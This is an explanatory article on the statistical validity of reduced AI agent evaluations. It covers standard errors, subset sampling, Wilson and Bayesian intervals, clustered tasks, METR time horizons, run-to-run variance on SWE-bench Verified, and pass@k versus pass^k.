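# Statistical validity of reduced and diagnostic evaluations of AI agents

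## What an agent evaluation measures and how it is reduced

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over several steps. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or running a command, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or its budget runs out. Developers, buyers and regulators compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, collections of test cases with a rule for marking each one. Full evaluations are expensive, so many published scores rest on a few dozen test cases that the agent attempted once. Whether such a score is good evidence or nearly worthless depends on the claim it is used to support.

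The software around the model is its scaffold, which many papers call a harness. It manages the tools, memory, retries and order of steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calls the model and scaffold together the system. An agent score always applies to the pair, because a model cannot open files or run commands without a scaffold.

### One benchmark, 5,000 runs

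A coding benchmark might have 500 tasks, like the widely used SWE-bench Verified, each a real bug report from a software project. The agent edits the code, and then a grader (Anthropic's term for the logic that scores an attempt) runs the project's tests and records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. One complete attempt at one task is a run, also called a trial or rollout. Giving the agent every task ten times produces 5,000 runs. If the agent solves a task in seven of its ten runs, its pass rate on that task is 0.7. Its benchmark score is the average pass rate over the 500 tasks.

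An average score doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, an agent that always solves the same 300 and never solves the other 200 has a true score of 60%, and so does an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task. A single run of each isn't enough to tell them apart. On a second run, the first agent would repeat its score exactly, while the second would solve a different set of tasks and typically score about two points above or below 60%.

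### What the runs cost, and what evaluators cut

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), evaluated nine models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The evaluation took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. For most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, they ran each task only once, and they cite cost as the reason they did not estimate uncertainty. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-navigation benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

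*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the median HAL run through 50 SWE-bench tasks cost $163, or $3.26 per task, and the most expensive cost $1,600. These SWE-bench figures are somewhat high because HAL calculated costs at full token prices, ignoring the discount for cached text. Running one agent on all the HAL benchmarks in the study cost roughly $800. At the median of $3.26 per task, the 5,000 runs in the example would cost about $16,300 for a single agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that HAL itself would cost roughly $320,000 if every combination had eight runs.

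Evaluators save money by using fewer tasks, running each task fewer times (usually once), or shortening the candidate set, which is the list of tools, documents or other items the agent must choose from. HAL uses 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and runs each once, so it needs 50 runs instead of the 5,000 in the example.

Cutting tasks or runs only reduces the amount of data, but cutting the candidates an agent chooses from also changes how hard each task is. An agent that picks at random is right 1% of the time with 100 tools and 10% of the time with ten. The score on the short list therefore estimates a different number from the score on the long one, however many runs the evaluator does.

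A reduced evaluation stands in for a fuller design. The fullest design, a full controlled evaluation, covers the whole task set, holds conditions equal between agents and fixes the analysis beforehand. Diagnostic tests have a different purpose, which is to find failures rather than estimate how often they happen.

### Three target quantities

The target quantity is the exact number or ordering that the evaluator wants to know. It determines what an agent's score, such as 60%, estimates.

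An evaluation may be meant to estimate the agent's score on a fixed task set, meaning the average of its true success probabilities on exactly those tasks, which endless reruns would reveal. That is often enough for a developer who reruns the same suite after every change to a scaffold. It may instead be meant to estimate the expected score on new tasks from the same source, which is more useful to a buyer who wants the agent to fix her own bugs. NIST, the US standards institute, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, following *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) had already treated benchmark questions as draws from an unseen "question universe" and argued that the average over that universe is the real object of interest. The evaluator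 may also want to estimate the difference between the agent's score and another agent's, which is what most people read a leaderboard for.

Estimating an agent's performance on a whole benchmark from a subset of its tasks adds uncertainty, even when the benchmark is fixed. If the agent is run on 50 of 500 tasks, its results on the other 450 are unknown.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target quantity that is due to chance. For the expected score on new tasks, with one run on each of n independently drawn tasks and an observed score p, the usual estimate is

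SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.24/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, to each side, from roughly 46% to 74%. The 95% means that if evaluators kept drawing fresh sets of 50 tasks and computing intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the target. This is approximate, since small samples call for better formulas. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

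Leaderboard gaps are often smaller than this. On *HAL*, the live leaderboard from Princeton University's SAgE team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort leads on the 50 SWE-bench tasks with 72%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its ordinary setting follow with 68% each, a difference of two tasks.

### Precise for one target, weak for another

The formula above lumps together two kinds of chance: which tasks landed in the sample, and how each run happened to go. To separate them, write V_task for the variance of the agent's true success probability from task to task, and V_run for the average variance of a single run's outcome on a given task. With n tasks and k runs of each,

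SE for this task set = √(V_run/(nk))

SE for new tasks = √((V_task + V_run/k)/n).

More runs shrink only the V_run terms. For example, a hypothetical agent that succeeds 90% of the time on three fifths of the tasks and 15% of the time on the rest has a true score of 60%, a V_run of 0.105 and a V_task of 0.135. The two variances add up to 0.24, which is the p(1 − p) of the simple formula. A second agent's success rate is exactly five percentage points lower on every task. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

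| Design | Score on this task set | Expected score on new tasks | Difference from the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 1.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Running 50 tasks ten times each takes the same number of runs as running 500 tasks once each. Both designs estimate the score on their own task set with a standard error of about 1.4 points. But for the score on new tasks, the 50-task design has a standard error of 5.4 points, an interval of about ±11, because repeated runs don't correct for an unrepresentative sample of tasks. The same 50-task result is much better evidence of how the agent compares with its rival. The five-point gap between them is more than twice its standard error, because both agents faced the same tasks and an easy sample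 raises both scores without changing the difference. With only one run of each of the 50 tasks, the gap can't be distinguished from noise.

The last column is too optimistic, because a real rival agent would be better on some tasks and worse on others, and that variation adds error when the claim extends to new tasks. Comparing two agents on the same tasks cancels more of the variation between tasks when the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 in the scores of 2024 frontier models on popular question-and-answer benchmarks.

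Published runs show the same split between targets. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the coding scaffold of that name, reports six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. The scores ranged from 17.33% to 18.67%, with an average of 17.94% and a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The agent solved 32.67% of the tasks at least once in the six runs, so many individual results must have changed between runs even though the totals barely moved. The paper's success rates for one attempt and for the better of two imply that the six-run average has a standard error of about 0.6 points for those 300 tasks and about 1.8 points for new tasks of the same kind. They also imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between single runs, nearly three times the reported figure, so the six totals were probably this close by chance.

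In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. These figures measure variation on a fixed set of tasks, so they exclude the additional error from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

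### Errors that more data does not shrink

The errors discussed so far are random and average out as tasks and runs accumulate. Systematic error comes from a fault in the procedure. It recurs every time the evaluator repeats the procedure, and the standard error does not include it.

Kapoor and colleagues ran into several such faults. When an agent hit a provider's rate limit and its scaffold did not retry, the framework marked the answer wrong, even though the infrastructure had failed. This lowers the score, and it also biases comparisons when one provider has tighter limits than another. The official scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, could inflate scores instead, because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Kapoor's team had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold before they found the leak by analyzing the logs, and they discarded the results.

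Automatic graders can also be wrong. The HAL leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5, running in the Claude Code scaffold, at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. Manual grading puts it at 95.5%. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the gap is about eight tasks, or nearly three times the standard error of the automatic score. Rerunning the agent a hundred times with the same grader would have made the score more precise without correcting the grading errors.

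### Reliability and validity

Reliability, in the sense psychologists use for tests, is the share of the observed variation between agents that reflects lasting differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error).

If the true scores of the agents on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of ten points and each measured score has an independent standard error of 6.9 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 48), or 0.68. With a standard error of 1.7 points, it is 0.97. Many papers on agents instead use "reliability" to mean whether one agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task.

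Reliability, like the standard error, depends on the claim being made. Hardy and colleagues estimated it from HAL and a second collection of benchmarks. For ranking complete systems, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks. For ranking the underlying models from the same runs, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

A benchmark is valid if its score measures what its users say it measures, and it can be highly reliable without being valid. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original TAU-bench. Ten runs of this agent would each score 38%, with no run-to-run error, but the score would not measure skill in customer service. Web agents that find the answer key online raise a similar doubt. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of this on AssistantBench,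 a benchmark of web research tasks.

Adding more tasks built the same way does not help here, because they have the same flaw. Hardy and colleagues therefore limit their claims to new tasks like those in the benchmarks, not real-world use in general. Choosing benchmarks carefully does not guarantee that their tasks are free of such flaws either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the HAL paper, describes surveying 30 agent benchmarks and keeping nine whose tasks had high construct validity, including the TAU-bench airline tasks.

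## How few tasks widen the error of a score

A score of 60% on 50 tasks predicts the agent's score on new tasks only to within about 14 points either way. This margin is based on the assumption that the 50 tasks are a random sample from a larger set of tasks. Miller (2024) explained this assumption for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and it applies unchanged to agents.

Miller assumes that an evaluator drew the questions at random from a super-population, the infinite and unseen "question universe" of the previous section. If the draws are independent, the earlier formula for new tasks gives the standard error, √((V_task + V_run/k)/n). This error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

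### A subset of a fixed benchmark

Often the evaluator has a more modest aim. She runs 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks to save money and wants to know what the agent would have scored on all 500. No infinite population is needed here. If she picks n of the N tasks at random, the standard error against the full score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N).

The quantity 1 − n/N is the share of the benchmark she did not run, so it is zero when she runs all N tasks.

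This correction applies to the score from one full pass, luck included. If she wants the average of the agent's true success probabilities on the 500 tasks, only the between-task part of the variance shrinks this way:

SE = √(((1 − n/N) × V_task + V_run/k)/n).

The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the earlier hypothetical agent, which has a true score of 60%, a V_task of 0.135 and a V_run of 0.105. It attempts each task once.

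| Tasks run, out of 500 | Score from one full pass | True average on the 500 tasks | Expected score on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 250 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 450 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

When an evaluator runs a tenth of the benchmark, the finite population correction reduces the standard error by only 5%. The score on a 50-task subset is therefore almost as imprecise an estimate of the full benchmark score as it is of performance on new tasks. The correction becomes large only when the evaluator runs a large share of the tasks, which saves little work.

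Real results fit the formula well. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) took the published per-task results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified and repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 tasks at random. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The formula gives 7.4 points for a system that solves 60% of the tasks and 7.0 for one that solves 70%.

### Tasks that nobody drew at random

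An obvious objection to the super-population is that nobody sampled from it. SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 Python repositories, and nobody chose those repositories at random from the world's software. Benchmark builders use what they can find, license and grade automatically, which statisticians call a convenience sample. On this view, a 95% interval for "new tasks" has no population to refer to, because we can only describe the population as "tasks like the ones we happened to get".

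When tasks weren't chosen at random, the usual defense of the interval is that it still gives a minimum uncertainty. If 50 random tasks would leave an error of 14 points either way, then 50 tasks chosen for convenience leave a buyer with at least that much doubt about her own tasks, plus an unknown bias. This seems right for most claims that reach beyond the benchmark, but an evaluator who deliberately balances the sample can do slightly better than random drawing. In Qiu's data, taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a standard deviation 4% smaller than taking 40 tasks at random. For a claim about the 500 tasks alone, the evaluator can avoid the problem by drawing a random subset of them.

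The bias can be substantial, and sometimes its direction is known. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests agents mostly on self-contained software tasks with automatic grading. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A score from the clean tasks would therefore tend to overstate performance on messy ones.

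### Why the usual interval fails on small samples

Even if the tasks are independent random draws, the interval of 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score can be wrong, because it relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem applies to the average of many independent draws, which approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, but it doesn't give the number of draws needed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this with simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They measured the coverage of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval had a coverage of only 92.5%, and coverage was lower with smaller datasets.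 Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also had less than 95% coverage.

The problem comes from estimating p(1 − p) from the observed score. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will solve every task in a 20-task test about 12% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate. Across all possible scores, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time. When the score is near 0% or 100%, the interval can also extend past those limits. Bowyer and colleagues found both failures in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark by LangChain. Models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter.

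This matters more when the sample is small. Miller recommends the normal interval for benchmarks with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. They deliberately give no exact cutoff, although in their paper's title they advise against using the interval with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints". A coverage shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 questions is tolerable, but the problem is serious at 20 tasks and a high score. Agent benchmarks with 20 to 50 tasks are common.

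### Better intervals for 14 successes in 20

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval. Any extra computation they need is negligible compared with running an agent.

The Wilson interval does not estimate the standard error from the observed score. It keeps every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, calculating the standard error from that candidate rate. Solving for the endpoints gives, with z = 1.96,

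(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval's center moves toward 50%, and the interval cannot shrink to zero width or extend outside the range from 0% to 100%. For an agent with a true success rate of 90% tested on 20 tasks, the interval contains the true rate 96% of the time.

The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible. After s successes in n tasks, the distribution for the rate becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. The main simulations somewhat favored this method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution. When they reran the tests with other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal interval's.

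An older alternative is the exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. It excludes a possible true success rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one, or of a score at least as low, would be below 2.5%. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% for independent tasks with a common success rate, but the intervals are often wider than necessary.

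| Method | Success rate after 14 successes in 20 | Failure rate after 0 failures in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 49.9% to 90.1% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 48.1% to 85.5% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Exact | 45.7% to 88.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, even starting distribution | 47.8% to 85.4% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

For 14 successes in 20, the choice of method moves the endpoints by a few percentage points. All four intervals are wide enough that the agent's success rate on new tasks could be one half or more than four fifths. Using a better formula makes the estimate of this uncertainty more accurate but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

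### What zero failures can show

The methods disagree much more when the evaluator sees no failures at all. Suppose she wants to know whether a customer-service agent ever issues a refund without checking who is asking. She gives it 20 varied tasks in which it could make this mistake, and it never does. The normal interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that 20 tasks are enough to prove the agent never makes this mistake. The exact interval runs from 0% to 16.8%.

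If an agent's true failure rate is f, its chance of passing all 20 tasks is (1 − f)^20. The upper limit on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 2.5%, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/20) = 0.168. Smaller failure rates are easier to miss. An agent that fails 5% of the time passes all 20 tasks 36% of the time, and one that fails 1% of the time does so 82% of the time. An agent with a 5% failure rate would fail about 500 times in 10,000 such requests.

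Some evaluators care only about the upper limit and put the whole 5% of allowed error on that side, which lowers the limit for 20 clean tasks to 13.9%. A common approximation for this one-sided limit is 3/n, which gives 15% here and gets closer to the exact value as n grows.

An evaluator who sees no failures in 20 tasks can therefore report that the behavior was not observed in those tasks, but not that the agent never does it. One genuine failure proves that the behavior occurs, while a run without failures only puts an upper limit on how often it can occur on tasks drawn the same way. Bringing the two-sided upper limit below 1% takes 368 independent tasks without a failure, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 3,688. Claims that a dangerous behavior is absent usually concern rates at least this low, which a few dozen randomly drawn tasks can't establish.

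### Related tasks carry less information

These calculations assume independent tasks, but benchmark builders often make tasks in groups. They write a template and vary the numbers, take several bugs from one repository, or attach several questions to one document. An agent that can handle one task in such a group can probably handle the others, so the evaluator learns less from each extra task.

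Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For groups of m tasks each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of variation in task results that lies between groups of tasks. At ρ = 0 the grouping makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 all tasks in a group give the same result. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide the same information.

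If 50 tasks come from 10 templates, five from each, and results within a template have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 50 tasks then carry as much information as about 17 independent tasks, and at a score of 60%, the standard error rises from 6.9 to 12 points. Writing more variants barely helps, because even 500 tasks from the same 10 templates would carry as much information as about 20 independent tasks. Only new templates can raise that limit. A clean safety record needs the same discount, since 20 variants of four situations are weaker evidence than 20 unrelated situations.

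Miller's remedy is to calculate a clustered standard error from the results themselves:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

Here s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. When scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Miller compared the clustered and ordinary standard errors using Anthropic's 2024 models. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages, but only 1.10 times as large on the reading benchmark RACE-H.

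Qiu measured how badly the ordinary 95% interval can fail when the groups are few. The evaluations ran a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, without an agent scaffold, on 100 problems each from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of grade-school mathematics problems from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of 10 templates. The interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

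The effect was much smaller for the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where the median ρ for repositories was 0.034, against about 0.74 for the templates. Taking 40 tasks from just two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Much of the effect came from some repositories having harder tasks, and the median ρ fell to 0.012 once Qiu adjusted for difficulty. Giving every repository an equal chance of selection also lowered the average score by three to four points, because small repositories then counted as much as large ones.

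Clustered methods estimate how much groups differ using only the groups in the sample, so they are unreliable when there are few groups. With one repository, they cannot estimate that variation at all. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to build intervals, coverage was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered normal intervals also had too little coverage on small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group maintained its coverage, but its assumptions matched the way they had generated the data.

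It is better to estimate ρ from results outside the evaluation. Qiu estimated it from ten earlier SWE-bench submissions, then widened the ordinary interval for other submissions by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals had 94% or 95% coverage, even for tasks from a single repository, and three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as ten. This takes little extra work because the earlier results are already public. The estimate is still a planning figure for a typical agent, since ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most submissions. It also covers only SWE-bench's own 500 tasks, so predicting an agent's score on a repository outside the benchmark's twelve would still be extrapolation.

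### METR's shortage of long tasks

An evaluation can have hundreds of tasks and still have too few of the ones that determine its score. The best-known example is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR runs an agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success probability against human time, and takes the horizon from the point where the curve crosses 50%. Locating that point precisely requires enough tasks on both sides of it.

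Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite take a human 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a notice to its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Running each of the five long tasks six times gives 30 runs, but still only five tasks. Solving three of the five would give a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%. Repeating runs helps little when an agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve also uses results from shorter tasks, but they help only if the curve has the right shape.

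The uncertainty is large compared with the progress METR is trying to track. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in the original plot at four months. At that pace, the interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans about 11 months of progress. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). It ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, which was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

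The published intervals leave out some of the error. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

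Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and let the data determine the shape of the curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

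Re-estimating horizons on a different suite checks the intervals more directly. METR did this for 14 models when it introduced the larger 1.1 suite in January 2026, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). This gives some support to the intervals for the models of the time, but it doesn't show that intervals are reliable for horizons near the top of the suite.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes newer METR evaluations that address the shortage of long tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that the added tasks would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. More long tasks should reduce the sampling error at the top of the scale, though not any systematic error in the estimated human times.

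## How few runs per task hide an agent's variability

An agent's score depends partly on chance, both in which tasks are chosen and in how the agent performs, since it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell how much of the error comes from the agent's inconsistency.

### Ten passes through the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running coding agents on all of SWE-bench Verified ten times. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding) and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at both its recommended temperature and temperature 0. The 12 configurations each made ten passes through 500 tasks, for a total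 of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average score in percent and the standard deviation between passes in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
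| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier are the gaps between each configuration's best and worst passes. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature averaged 23.9%, but a team that made only one pass could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation is a better summary than the range because the range tends to widen with more passes. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes by the same agent differ by two points or more about one time in three. Many papers claim improvements of about two points from single passes.

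The standard deviation is only 1.5 points because each pass covers 500 tasks, so most of the random variation on individual tasks averages out. On a random 50 of those tasks, the standard deviation of the same agent's score between passes would be about 4.7 points.

The choice of tasks adds further error. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, averaging ten passes gives its SWE-bench Verified score a standard error of about 0.5 points. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample, the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is still about 1.6 points, and more passes would barely lower it.

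### How identical runs come apart

A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, so ten passes should be identical. In practice they can differ, because servers process requests in groups, and both the grouping and the hardware affect how numbers are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model chooses when two have nearly equal probabilities.

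Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but ten passes estimate it only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, so its temperature-0 score would be a poor guide to its performance at the recommended setting.

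Once two runs differ by one token, every later token depends on a different text. The agent then makes different tool calls and gets different results, so the runs diverge further. In nano-agent, two DeepSWE-preview runs on the same task first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

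In one example, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in the Django web framework support iteration. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with a phrase about searching for the class and the other with a phrase about checking the source code. One agent then searched only the file where it assumed the class would be, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

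Early divergence explains how outcomes can differ but doesn't predict how often they will, because almost all pairs of runs diverge early, including pairs that both solve the task. Many first differences are only in wording. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect variance to grow as agents take on longer tasks, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary task length. Any growth is also limited, because the variance of a success-or-failure outcome can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when the agent has an even chance of success.

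### Succeeding once in k attempts, or every time

Researchers use two further measures to show how much an agent's results vary between attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks, and both equal the ordinary score at k = 1. *τ-bench* (2024), the TAU-bench paper, introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. Pass@k makes sense when something can pick out a successful attempt, as unit tests do for code.

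To estimate them, the evaluator makes T runs of each task, with T at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. There are C(T, k) ways to choose k of the T runs, and C(c, k) of those choices contain only successes. The estimates are therefore

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(T, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(T − c, k) / C(T, k).

Suppose an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 21 contain only successes, so the task's pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. Its pass@5 is 100%, because with only three failures, any five runs include a success.

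DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had an average score of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. So in a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time and had mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with mixed results on about 27%.

These numbers can't be calculated from the average score alone. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass^5 would be 0.344^5, or 0.5%, and its pass@5 would be 88%. The real figures are much closer together because some tasks are easy for this agent and others are too hard. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so neither can be interpreted unless the evaluator states k.

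Raising each task's observed success rate to the k-th power overestimates pass^k on average. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) estimates pass^5 this way for 12 voice agents, which handle calls such as flight rebookings, using five runs of each agent on each of 213 tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task has a true pass^5 of 3.1%, but the fifth power of its observed success rate in five runs averages 11%. The paper's headline result is that pass@5 exceeded pass^5 by a median of 44 points on accuracy. Since the method inflates pass^5, the real gap is probably larger.

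### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs often has to choose between covering many tasks and repeating a few. The opening section's formula for the expected score on new tasks shows which is better.

Suppose the agent's true success probability on task i is p_i. The average outcome of T runs on that task is p_i plus an average of T independent run errors. Its variance across randomly drawn tasks is therefore V_task + V_run/T. The benchmark score averages n such task results, which divides the variance by n:

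Var = V_task/n + V_run/(nT).

Many papers write σ_b² (between tasks) for V_task and σ_w² (within tasks) for V_run. With a fixed budget of B = nT runs, the last term is V_run/B no matter how the runs are divided among tasks. Only V_task/n depends on that division, and it shrinks as n grows. The best way to estimate performance on new tasks is therefore to run as many different tasks as the budget allows, once each.

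The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 runs with V_task = 0.15, V_run = 0.10 and a true score of 50%.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Score on the tasks run | Expected score on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 12.4 |

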